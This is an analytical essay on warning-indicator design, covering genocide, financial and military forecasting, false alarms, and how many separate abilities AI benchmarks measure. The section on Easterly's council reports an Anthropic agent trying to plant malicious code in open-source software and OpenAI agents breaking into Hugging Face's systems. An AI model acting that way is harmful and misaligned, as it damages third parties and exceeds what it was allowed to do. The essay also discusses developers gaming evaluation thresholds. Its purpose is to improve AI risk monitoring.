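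Hazlett also tried to forecast whether genocide would begin in the following year, which is closer to what people usually mean by early warning. With a 10 per cent cutoff, this model gave 67 warnings, of which 14 were correct. Another 17 came too early, before genocides that did eventually happen. A crisis that began with a war was more likely to lead to genocide at some point, but genocide was less likely to begin in any particular year while a war was going on. Hazlett attributes this to crises with wars lasting much longer, which spreads the risk over more years. A checklist that counted war as a warning sign would therefore be right only for forecasts of whether a crisis will ever lead to genocide.

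Harff made a similar distinction in remarks that the Auschwitz Institute published: "Risk assessment we do fine—early warning, not so." For the Clinton administration, Harff had tracked political events daily to see which ones turned small clashes into genocide. The work was informative but took too much time to continue.

### The United Nations checklist

The United Nations uses a much longer list. The 2010 *Analysis Framework* of its Office of the Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide has eight categories of factors, which it explicitly leaves unranked. The UN's later *Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes* (2016) contains well over a hundred indicators and also covers crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Secretary-General sent it to the General Assembly and the Security Council as a tool for assessing risk anywhere in the world.

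Nobody appears to have published a test of these indicators against later events. Such a test would be hard to run because the framework has no formula for turning the indicators into a probability or a yes-or-no warning. Two analysts could agree on every indicator for a country and still disagree about how much danger it was in. A researcher would first have to invent a scoring rule, and a bad result might then be due to that rule rather than the indicators.

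The framework may still be useful even if its indicators don't predict anything. It can remind investigators to ask about things they would otherwise forget, and it gives officials in different countries a common vocabulary. But it would be a mistake to treat the number of boxes ticked as a measure of risk, because nobody knows whether countries with more ticks have more atrocities.

*Genocide Forecasting* (Goldsmith and Butcher, 2017) comes closest to a test. It collects the public warnings that the UN's special advisers issued between 2011 and 2015, which covered 13 countries. According to the Political Instability Task Force's records, genocide or political mass murder began in two countries during those years, the Central African Republic in 2013 and Iraq in 2014. The advisers warned about each country in the same year that the killing began there, but the yearly data do not show which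 came first.

By this standard, the advisers' warnings were correct for two of the 13 countries. The standard is harsh, because the advisers also warn about atrocities short of genocide, and some warnings may have helped to prevent a genocide. The advisers also use their own judgement, so their record is not a direct test of any checklist.

Goldsmith and Butcher mainly wanted to check their own forecasts. Their Atrocity Forecasting Project uses 19 predictors, ranging from infant mortality and ethnic divisions to elections and guerrilla tactics. It had listed the 15 countries most at risk of genocide in 2011–2015. They compared this list with one of 20 countries that Harff and a colleague, Ted Gurr, had produced for 2011. Five of the 15 countries and four of the 20 later received a UN warning, a difference that was not statistically significant.

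The project made an impressive forecast when it put the Central African Republic at the top of its list using data that ended in 2010, well before the 2013 coup drew wider attention to the country. But it missed Iraq, and two of its five successes, Libya and Syria, are less impressive than they look because the UN had already warned about both in 2011, before the project published its list in August 2012.

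The list of nineteen predictors did about as well as a much shorter list, or slightly better. Both groups published country rankings that others could later check, which matters more here than the number of predictors. The UN framework is longer than either list, and there is no way to tell whether its extra indicators help.

### Currency crises and the crash of 2008

Economists already had several models for predicting currency crises when Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997 and the trouble spread across East Asia. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) asked how well three of these models would have prepared someone using them in late 1996.

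Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's model used 15 monthly indicators, including exports, foreign reserves and whether the currency was overvalued. Each indicator gave a signal when it crossed a threshold based on past crises. The model added up the signals, giving more weight to indicators that had raised fewer false alarms. Frankel and Rose fitted a regression with more than a dozen variables to yearly data from developing countries. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco used only a few variables, mainly overvaluation, rapid growth in bank lending and low reserves, to explain which countries had suffered after Mexico's crisis of 1994–95.

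Berg and Pattillo found that two of the three models gave no useful forecasts of the Asian crisis. The third, with a moderately long list of 15 indicators, did better than guessing, but not well enough to rely on. The model with the shortest list failed, probably in part because it had been fitted to a single episode. But Frankel and Rose's long list failed too, so length does not explain the ranking. The best model's designers had checked each indicator against many past crises and weighted it by its record, and few AI checklists are built in a similar way.

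After the 2008 crash, Rose and Spiegel (2012) tried a much wider search in *Cross-country causes and consequences of the 2008 crisis*. They tested more than 60 possible causes, including bank regulation, house prices, trade deficits and government policy, to see whether anything measurable in 2006 or earlier could explain why some countries suffered more than others. They measured the damage in 107 countries by combining changes in economic output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates.

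Most of the causes that commentators had blamed for the crisis showed no clear link with how badly a country suffered. Rose and Spiegel got this result even though their task was easier than a forecaster's. They already knew when the crisis had happened and only had to work out where it was worst. They concluded that early warning systems, which must also predict the timing, deserve scepticism.

But the study covered 107 countries in only one crisis. Much of the damage came from a shock that began in the United States and spread through banks and trade, and the study left out these links between countries. Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, got a more encouraging result by starting from the indicators that had worked best in research on earlier crises. One of these, the size of a country's foreign reserves, helped to explain which countries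 suffered in 2008–09. This is some support for keeping a short list of indicators with a good record, even if a broad search through a single disaster finds little.

### The yield curve

The most successful single indicator in economics may be the *yield curve*, which compares the interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Investors usually demand a higher rate for lending over ten years than over three months. When the ten-year rate is lower, the curve is *inverted*. This often means investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates, which it tends to do when the economy weakens.

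*Predicting U.S. Recessions* (Estrella and Mishkin, 1998) tested out of sample how well the yield curve, share prices, the money supply and other indicators forecast recessions one to eight quarters ahead. Share prices were useful up to three quarters ahead. Beyond one quarter, the yield curve was the best single indicator, and it usually forecast better alone than in combination with others.

This is among the best evidence for using a small set of indicators. The indicator was simple, available daily and rarely revised, and adding others made the forecasts worse. The main weakness is that the United States had only four recessions between 1971 and the paper's publication, so a few lucky results could have made a big difference.

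The yield curve continued to signal recessions in new cases, inverting before those that began in 2001 and 2007. It also inverted in 2019, before the 2020 recession, though investors can hardly have foreseen the pandemic that caused it.

In October 2022 the ten-year rate fell below the three-month rate again, and it stayed lower for most of the next two years. Many forecasters expected a recession in 2023, but the economy grew in both 2023 and 2024. The curve returned to its normal shape at the end of 2024, and by late 2026 no recession had begun. A recession that began now would come about four years after the first warning, twice the longest lead time that Estrella and Mishkin tested.

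One false alarm doesn't prove that the yield curve has stopped working, since even an indicator that is right nine times out of ten is sometimes wrong. But this one may have had a specific cause. Inflation was unusually high in 2022, so investors could expect interest rates to fall simply because inflation would. The inversion would then have meant something different than inversions usually had in the past.

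Employment and consumer spending might have added little to a forecast in Estrella and Mishkin's tests, but they were better guides to whether a recession had begun. Because both stayed strong, people could recognise that the yield curve, their best indicator, was probably wrong. Anyone who watched only the yield curve would have had trouble noticing this.

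## Missed dangers and false alarms: what changes as a list grows

Watching extra indicators helped economists recognise the yield curve's false alarm. But if each indicator can set off an alarm by itself, a longer list produces more false alarms. The effect of adding indicators therefore depends on the rule for when their readings trigger an alarm.

### Four rules for raising an alarm

The simplest rule raises the alarm when any one indicator fires, meaning that it crosses a level its designers chose beforehand. Suppose each of *k* indicators has a chance *f* of firing in a month when no danger is coming. If they are independent, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so

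false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

When *f* is 2 per cent, a list of five indicators gives a false alarm in about 10 per cent of quiet months, and a list of fifty does so in 64 per cent. The agency with five would have about one such month a year, and the agency with fifty would have nearly eight.

A count rule waits until a set number of indicators fire in the same month, which reduces false alarms dramatically.

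| Indicators that must fire | False alarms with 5 indicators | False alarms with 50 indicators |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 64% |
| At least two | 0.4% | 26% |
| At least three | 0.01% | 8% |

Under the three-indicator rule, the list of fifty gives fewer false alarms than a list of five under the any-one rule, but it usually misses a danger that affects only one indicator. Even if that indicator fires 80 per cent of the time when the danger is coming, the alarm sounds only 22 per cent of the time, and almost always because unrelated indicators happened to fire in the same month.

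A weighted score lets a strong sign count for more than a weak one. If the indicators are independent, the natural weight comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely an indicator is to fire before the event than at other times. An indicator that fires before 80 per cent of events and in 2 per cent of quiet months has a ratio of 40, so when it fires it multiplies the odds of the event by 40. Five weak indicators, each with a ratio of 2, together multiply the odds by 32 if they all fire. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), recommends this kind of reasoning, which applies Bayes' theorem, partly because it makes analysts weigh evidence they would prefer to ignore. But someone has to estimate the ratios, and with few past events the estimates will be poor.

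The last option is to let an analyst judge all the indicators together. *A Watchman for All Seasons*, a declassified article by Davis on the CIA's website, describes an informal count rule. One abnormal gauge may mean little, but as more become abnormal together, the analyst "inches closer to the edge of his chair". An analyst can consider things that no formula includes, but can also go wrong in ways that are hard to detect beforehand, as happened in Israel in 1973. Nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate of this method without a record of past judgements.

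### Overlapping indicators and higher bars

The 64 per cent figure depends on the fifty indicators being independent. If all fifty were copies of one another, the rate would stay at 2 per cent. Half of each indicator's false alarms might instead come from a shared cause, such as a burst of news coverage, that sets off all fifty at once. The correlation between any two indicators would then be about 0.5, and the list would give a false alarm in 40 per cent of quiet months.

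Overlap therefore means a long list gives fewer false alarms, but it also makes the extra indicators less useful, because near-copies detect much the same dangers. It weakens the count rule too. In the example, the shared cause sets off all fifty indicators in 1 per cent of quiet months, so requiring ten or even forty of them to fire can't bring false alarms below that level. This is a serious problem for lists of AI test scores, which tend to rise together.

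Designers can also cut false alarms by raising the threshold at which each indicator goes off. For fifty independent indicators to raise no more false alarms than five, each one's false-alarm rate has to fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the readings follow a bell curve and a real danger raises one of them by three standard deviations, that indicator would detect the danger 83 per cent of the time at the old threshold but only 55 per cent of the time at the new one.

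US weather forecasters have made a similar trade. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites research showing that since 2012 the share of tornado warnings that are false has fallen, but forecasters have also detected a smaller share of tornadoes and given less lead time on average.

Bars also go out of date. Davis gives the example of the Soviet surface squadron in the Mediterranean, which was not there all year round before 1967 but later became permanent. An analyst who never reset the bar would have had a constant alarm, but resetting it every year risks making a slow build-up look normal. AI capabilities rise with almost every new generation of models, so anyone monitoring them faces the same choice.

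### The case for covering every route

The coverage argument is strongest when dangers are separate and only one indicator can detect each. In a hypothetical case, ten separate dangers could lead to an AI disaster, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of starting in a given month. Each has its own indicator, which fires 80 per cent of the time when that danger is coming and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. One agency watches all ten indicators and another watches three, and both use the any-one rule. The table shows the expected results for each agency over 1,000 months, in ten of which a danger is coming.

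| | Three indicators | Ten indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with an alarm | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Dangers missed | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| False alarms | 58 | 181 |
| Precision | 4.6% | 4.4% |

The longer list gives three times as many false alarms, but its precision is almost the same because each added indicator brings correct warnings as well as false ones. The agency with three indicators can't improve much by testing them more carefully, because even perfect versions of those indicators would give no information about the other seven routes.

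Whether an indicator is worth adding depends on costs. Let *p* be the chance that its danger is coming, *d* the chance that it then fires, *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm and *L* the loss that a timely response prevents, after subtracting the cost of the response. Ignoring the cost of collecting the data, the indicator pays if

*L*/*C* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*).

In the example, the break-even ratio is about 25. It would be 250 if the danger were ten times rarer, and 200 if the indicator detected only one danger in ten.

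The formula does not include the length of the list. A new indicator changes what the agency does only in months when no other indicator raises an alarm. Such months are equally likely whether the new indicator's danger is coming or no danger is, so the number of other indicators changes the new one's benefit and the harm from its false alarms in the same proportion, and cancels out. If every alarm gets the same response, a list of any length is therefore acceptable, provided each indicator on it is worth having.

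This is a strong argument, but it does not justify adding every indicator that sounds relevant. Nobody knows *d* for an untested indicator, and an indicator that fires no more often before a disaster than at other times has no value as a warning.

An enormous potential loss is a reason for permanent safeguards rather than a warning system, however many indicators the system has. Even when none of the ten indicators has raised an alarm, there is about a 0.2 per cent chance that a danger is coming. If the loss is more than about 485 times the cost of responding, the agency should therefore take precautions every month without waiting for an alarm.

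Long lists are more attractive when the first response to an alarm is easy. If an alarm only prompts an inspection, *C* is small and even a weak indicator may be worth including. Grabo thinks that a 10 per cent estimate of an attack on Pearl Harbor in early December 1941 would probably have led commanders to disperse the US fleet. At that probability, dispersal would have been worthwhile if it prevented losses more than nine times as large as the disruption it caused.

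### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

The formula assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Grabo calls the "cry-wolf" effect, in which repeated alarms make people less responsive, "a real hazard". Before Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, a well-placed German source had warned the Dutch repeatedly. Hitler kept postponing the attack, so each warning seemed false, although many had been correct when issued. According to Davis, the deputy chief of Dutch intelligence responded to the final warning by telephoning the German military attaché for reassurance. The attaché's wife reassured him, and he went home.

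Such stories can't show how often false alarms have this effect. Tornado warnings give better evidence, because about three quarters of US warnings are false and the rate varies from place to place.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, other things being equal. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. They estimated that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes. Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms even if forecasters then miss some storms, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

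Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a storm what they had done when they heard a warning, which casualty figures do not show. Where the share of false warnings was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower. People in those places did not think that false alarms were more common, which is odd if they had stopped responding because they had learned to distrust warnings. Almost two thirds of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result and note that most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

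Lim and colleagues then surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that neither the share of false warnings in a county nor the total number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act. The survey relied on people's own reports, as Trainor's did, so it doesn't overturn the casualty figures. The paper also cites work by Ripberger and colleagues in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the weather service. A short list that misses most dangers could therefore lose credibility too.

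In the ten-route example, for the short list to prevent as many disasters as the long one, officials would have to ignore about two thirds of the long list's alarms while acting on every alarm from the short one. The tornado studies don't suggest an effect that large. But they concern warnings that are right about one time in four and require people to shelter for a short time. An AI alarm that was right one time in 23 and required a company to withdraw its main product would face much more resistance.

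### Gaming a short list

A short public list shows people exactly what to avoid. If a developer knows that a score of 60 on one test triggers restrictions, it can train the model to score 59 without making it any safer. Military deception is often just as simple. Grabo observes that calling troop deployments an exercise can work even when the other side knows the trick.

A longer list gives some protection, but how much depends on the alarm rule. If any one indicator can trigger the alarm, the developer has to keep every indicator from firing to avoid it. If three must fire, it can let two fire. If the alarm depends on a weighted score, the developer can offset a bad reading by improving the items that are easiest to improve, much as good scores on some indicators hid Tunisia's problems in the Fragile States Index.

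How hard the indicators are to fake probably matters more than how many there are. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a declassified Cold War article, defines an indicator as a major action that the Soviet Union *must* take before it is ready to fight. An enemy can easily make a misleading speech, but it can't attack with unprepared bombers. A few indicators of this type would be harder to game than fifty self-reported scores. Keeping tests secret is another defence against gaming, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests predict anything.

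### Pearl Harbor and the problem of hindsight

The best-known objection to warning lists of any length is that people can tell which signs mattered only after the event. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) describes how the United States failed to anticipate Japan's December 1941 attack even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes. Several agencies held pieces of the relevant information, mixed in with many signals that pointed elsewhere. According to History News Network, warnings that year also concerned Siberia, the Dutch East Indies, the Philippines and, most often, the Panama Canal. Japan did attack the Dutch East Indies and the Philippines, but not Siberia or Panama.

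To judge how informative the signals about Hawaii were, one would also need to know how many similar signals pointed to Panama. Someone who reads only the Hawaii signals will think the attack was obvious. This comparison is the likelihood ratio again, and a history that starts from the disaster usually supplies only half of it. Grabo's remark that somebody had been right in every warning failure has the same limitation, because there were presumably also people who predicted attacks that never came.

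People often cite Wohlstetter's book for the view that too much information hides the signal, but its foreword also supports the opposite side. In it, the economist Thomas Schelling warns of "a poverty of expectations", an obsession with a few dangers that are "familiar rather than likely". A sparse set of indicators can have the same problem. A list drawn up in 1941 from the most familiar threats might have included Panama and left out Hawaii.

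The absence of a signal can also be informative. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies Bayes' theorem to Pearl Harbor and finds that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. A checklist that records only events would omit that silence.

People may fail to act even on a correct warning. Davis recounts that US aircraft at Clark Field in the Philippines were still parked wing-tip to wing-tip when Japanese planes attacked, about nine hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. Pearl Harbor had already given their commanders as clear a notice of war with Japan as any extra indicator could have. Schelling's foreword, as quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), lists among the causes of surprise people's tendency to wait until they are certain a crisis has come, when it is usually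 too late to act.

### Easterly's proposal for a weekly council

In August 2026 Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed an AI warning system based on judgement. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026) sets out the plan. The government would convene a weekly AI risks council of senior intelligence and security officials and technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models.

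Two recent incidents prompted the proposal. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, and OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had already called the break-in a "warning shot" and asked for the government to get more information.

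Each week the council would work out the "most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals and what the government should do if it were true. Its classified weekly assessment would set out the evidence for and against each scenario, what remains unknown, and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive the assessment and could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

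The plan handles coverage well. A council can consider a sign that nobody thought to list, and it can connect reports that rival companies would otherwise keep to themselves. It also makes a named person responsible for acting, which a checklist does not.

The plan is more vulnerable to the cry-wolf objection, because there will be a most dangerous plausible story every week, even when nothing is wrong. Grabo, who spent three decades as a warning analyst, rejects the idea that warning means assuming the worst case, because a service that always did so would lose all credibility. Easterly's requirement to give the evidence on both sides should help, but the plan sets no threshold for how likely a story must be before the official acts. If the council gave each story a probability, the official could weigh it against the downsides of responding, and others could later check how often the council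 had been right.

The argument for the council also relies on hindsight. Easterly cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, the *Challenger* explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed warnings. Like the famous intelligence failures, these cases can't show whether a weekly meeting would have distinguished the right signals from those that came to nothing.

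The Watch Committee, a group of senior US intelligence officers that met weekly from 1950 to 1975 to look for signs of a Communist attack, is a close precedent. According to Patton, staff screened reports from Friday to Monday, the agencies held preparatory meetings on Tuesday, and the committee drafted its conclusions on Wednesday. The staff were compiling a "massive" set of indicator lists, with a one-sheet version of each. Patton thought that joint discussion reduced false alarms, and also reported that the committee once got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being summoned.

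Other officials had criticized the committee for years, according to the CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975). One complaint was that its reports took a "least common denominator" approach, keeping to what every agency could accept. A review advised the committee to narrow its priorities to the most direct threats. In March 1975 the government replaced it with a small staff of analysts who could issue warnings when needed, offer their own interpretation and note major disagreements.

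An AI council could easily have the same problem, and its members would have stronger reasons to soften the conclusions. The companies would help judge incidents involving their own products and would control much of the evidence. Classification would make it harder for other developers to game the council but would also stop outside researchers from noticing what a company had left out. The council could reduce this risk by recording dissenting views and giving the government its own means of testing models.

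The existing US testing body is in a weak position to provide that check. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

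## How many separate abilities AI benchmarks measure

A rule that waits for several indicators to fire is useful only if they can fire separately. Testers score each new AI model on many *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks such as science questions or software bugs to fix. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the rest, twelve scores may contain little more information than two or three.

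### How factor analysis works

Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They use *factor analysis* to look for a few hidden quantities, called *factors*, that could explain the correlations among many tests.

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks use percentages and others use open-ended ratings, so the analyst rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns.

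The simplest explanation for these correlations is that each model has one general ability, and that

score on a benchmark = loading × general ability + specific part.

The *loading* measures how strongly the benchmark depends on general ability. The specific part is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If general ability also has a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with it and with one another, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

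Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark, 0.63 between maths and law, and 0.56 between coding and law. Loadings of 0.9 for maths, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for law reproduce all three correlations exactly. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains, which is 81 per cent for maths and 49 per cent for law.

One factor can usually fit the correlations among three benchmarks perfectly, so an analyst needs at least four to test whether one factor is enough. If a medical benchmark had a much higher correlation with a law benchmark than their loadings implied, the analyst could add a second factor for those two. Extra factors always improve the fit, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. In *parallel analysis*, the analyst keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding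 factor usually would in a table of random numbers of the same size.

### One large factor in twelve benchmarks

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied these methods to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on models from many developers. The July 2026 data cover 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. Zhu ran the main tests on the 96 configurations that had a score on every benchmark.

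The benchmarks included graduate-level science questions, physics research problems and banking workflows, yet all 66 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single weighted sum of the twelve scores, called the *first principal component*, accounted for 79.4 per cent of their variation. Each rescaled benchmark contributes one unit of variance, so this component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units. Parallel analysis compares the components with those from random tables of the same size, where the largest exceeds 1.79 units only one time in 20. The second component accounted for 0.91 units, below its random cutoff of 1.57, so the analysis kept only the first.

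Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu mainly wanted to know whether these four measure a separate economic ability, and found that they do not, according to a rule set before the analysis.

### What twelve correlated tests are worth

If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation ρ, the average of *k* benchmarks has (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k* times the variance of a single one. The average of *m* independent measurements has 1/*m* times the variance. Setting these equal gives

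effective number of tests = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For twelve benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79, the effective number is 12/9.69, or about 1.2, so averaging all twelve cancels about as much noise as averaging 1.2 independent tests. Adding more benchmarks of the same type would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.79, or about 1.27.

The effective number also limits how well a sum of test scores can predict something else, such as harm. By Dawes's formula, if five unrelated indicators each have a correlation of 0.3 with an outcome, their sum has a correlation of 0.67 with it. If the indicators are correlated with each other, the sum's correlation with the outcome is 0.3 multiplied by the square root of the effective number. For five benchmarks with correlations of 0.79 among themselves, that would be only 0.33. Twelve such benchmarks would also give 0.33, and adding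 more could not raise it above 0.34.

The calculation behind the figure of 1.2 treats whatever the benchmarks share as noise that averaging can't remove. But much of what they share is probably a real difference between strong and weak models, and overlap helps to measure that difference. If all the loadings were equal, one benchmark would have a correlation of 0.89 with the general factor, and the average of twelve would have a correlation of 0.99. So the figure doesn't mean that AI models have 1.2 abilities, or that testers could drop ten of the benchmarks without losing anything.

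The formula also applies only to sums and averages, and a benchmark that adds almost nothing to an average can still be the only one that detects a particular danger. The figure of 0.79 comes from a group that ranges from weak models to some of the strongest. Among models of similar strength, the correlations would probably be lower and the effective number higher.

### How much of the general factor is release date

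Scores on AI benchmarks could be correlated even if the benchmarks measure quite separate abilities, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among primary school children because both increase with age.

Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Zhu then removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores and repeated the factor analysis, extracting three factors both times so that the first could be compared with others. The first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 per cent to 59.6 per cent.

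The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval running from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 models, the fall was 24 points. Parallel analysis still found one factor after the adjustment, so release date does not explain all of the overlap. The part linked to release date at least partly reflects real improvement, since newer models benefit from better data and training methods.

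Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with model size in an older set of results. According to Zhu's summary, one factor explained 72 per cent of the shared variation and tracked the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Twelve tests would be worth about 1.5 independent tests at the first correlation and 1.9 at the second.

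Kearns then built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that did not separate size from ability. This separation also matters when a general score is used as a warning indicator, because a score that largely tracks size or release date will tend to reach a new high with every generation of models, even if the latest ones are not dangerous in a new way.

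### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. But its scores came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

Other researchers have found more factors. According to Zhu's review, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 with 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026 with 60 models and 44 benchmarks. One reason for the difference is the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does, along with a target for the total variation explained. In small samples, factors in random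 data can easily pass Kaiser's rule. On Zhu's own data, both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis gave one factor, but another common criterion gave four.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because a factor can only represent something that several of them measure. If a list contains only one hacking benchmark, an ability specific to hacking can't appear as a factor. It is instead mixed with luck in that benchmark's specific part.

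*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models' answers to questions from six benchmarks. The table gives each structure's error on the data used to fit it, where lower is better, and its AUROC for predicting held-out answers.

| Structure | Fitting error | AUROC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
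| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General factor acting through one ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One ability per benchmark, all correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus one unrelated factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus one correlated factor per benchmark | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, had the lowest fitting error but did much worse on the held-out answers, a sign of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues chose a general factor plus one unrelated factor per benchmark. This structure did better than the general factor alone, which suggests that individual benchmarks contain information that an overall score leaves out.

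### Several factors predict better than one

Zhu tested this more directly by hiding one of the four economic benchmarks at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Release date and facts about the model's size explained 46 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, while the average of the other eleven benchmarks explained 77 per cent. Replacing that average with three factors raised the figure to 81 per cent and cut the squared error by about a sixth, and the 95 per cent interval for the improvement excluded zero. Predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks also improved on average.

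This is consistent with parallel analysis finding only one factor, because the two tests have different standards. In parallel analysis, a second factor counts only if it stands out clearly from chance, which is difficult to show with 96 configurations. A weaker factor can still make forecasts slightly more accurate.

The improvement depends on the forecasting method. Zhu found it with ridge regression and a closely related method, which both predict with a weighted sum. Two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups using a series of cutoffs, did worse with three factors than with the simple average. For one of them, a random forest, the squared error nearly doubled. Both had also done worse than ridge regression with the average alone, probably because 96 cases are too few for such flexible methods. The ridge regression result is therefore more convincing, but the gain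 is small and not guaranteed.

When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors. The test therefore doesn't show how well science and maths scores alone would predict a type of work that no benchmark on the list covers. A warning system has to make that harder prediction when a new danger appears.

### A single scale for every model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

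1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88 per cent. The method finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores together. It can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link the tests they did take.

A long list of benchmarks is valuable even if they all measure the same ability. A benchmark can't show which of two models is stronger if it is so easy that both get nearly everything right or so hard that both score zero. Testers therefore need benchmarks at many levels of difficulty, and new ones as models improve.

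The single number predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81 per cent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The scale also depends on which benchmarks it happens to include. The 38 benchmarks probably lean towards maths and reasoning, and splitting any one of them in two would roughly double its influence. A scale built mostly from maths tests could fail to show that a model was unusually good at something else, such as manipulating people.

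Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could detect sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. In simulations with no acceleration, however, it gave a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

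### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A general score is least reliable when a developer deliberately changes one ability. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download. Developers have little control over a model once people have downloaded it. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from its training data and practice tasks while keeping the model's general coding skills.

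*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of the model trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

A general index would barely show this. If the hacking test were one of twelve equally weighted tests and the other scores stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.8 points. If the index left out hacking, it would not change. Even a coding benchmark could be a poor guide to hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, almost level with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but Moonshot says the Kimi model's hacking skills are still behind those of the best closed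 models.

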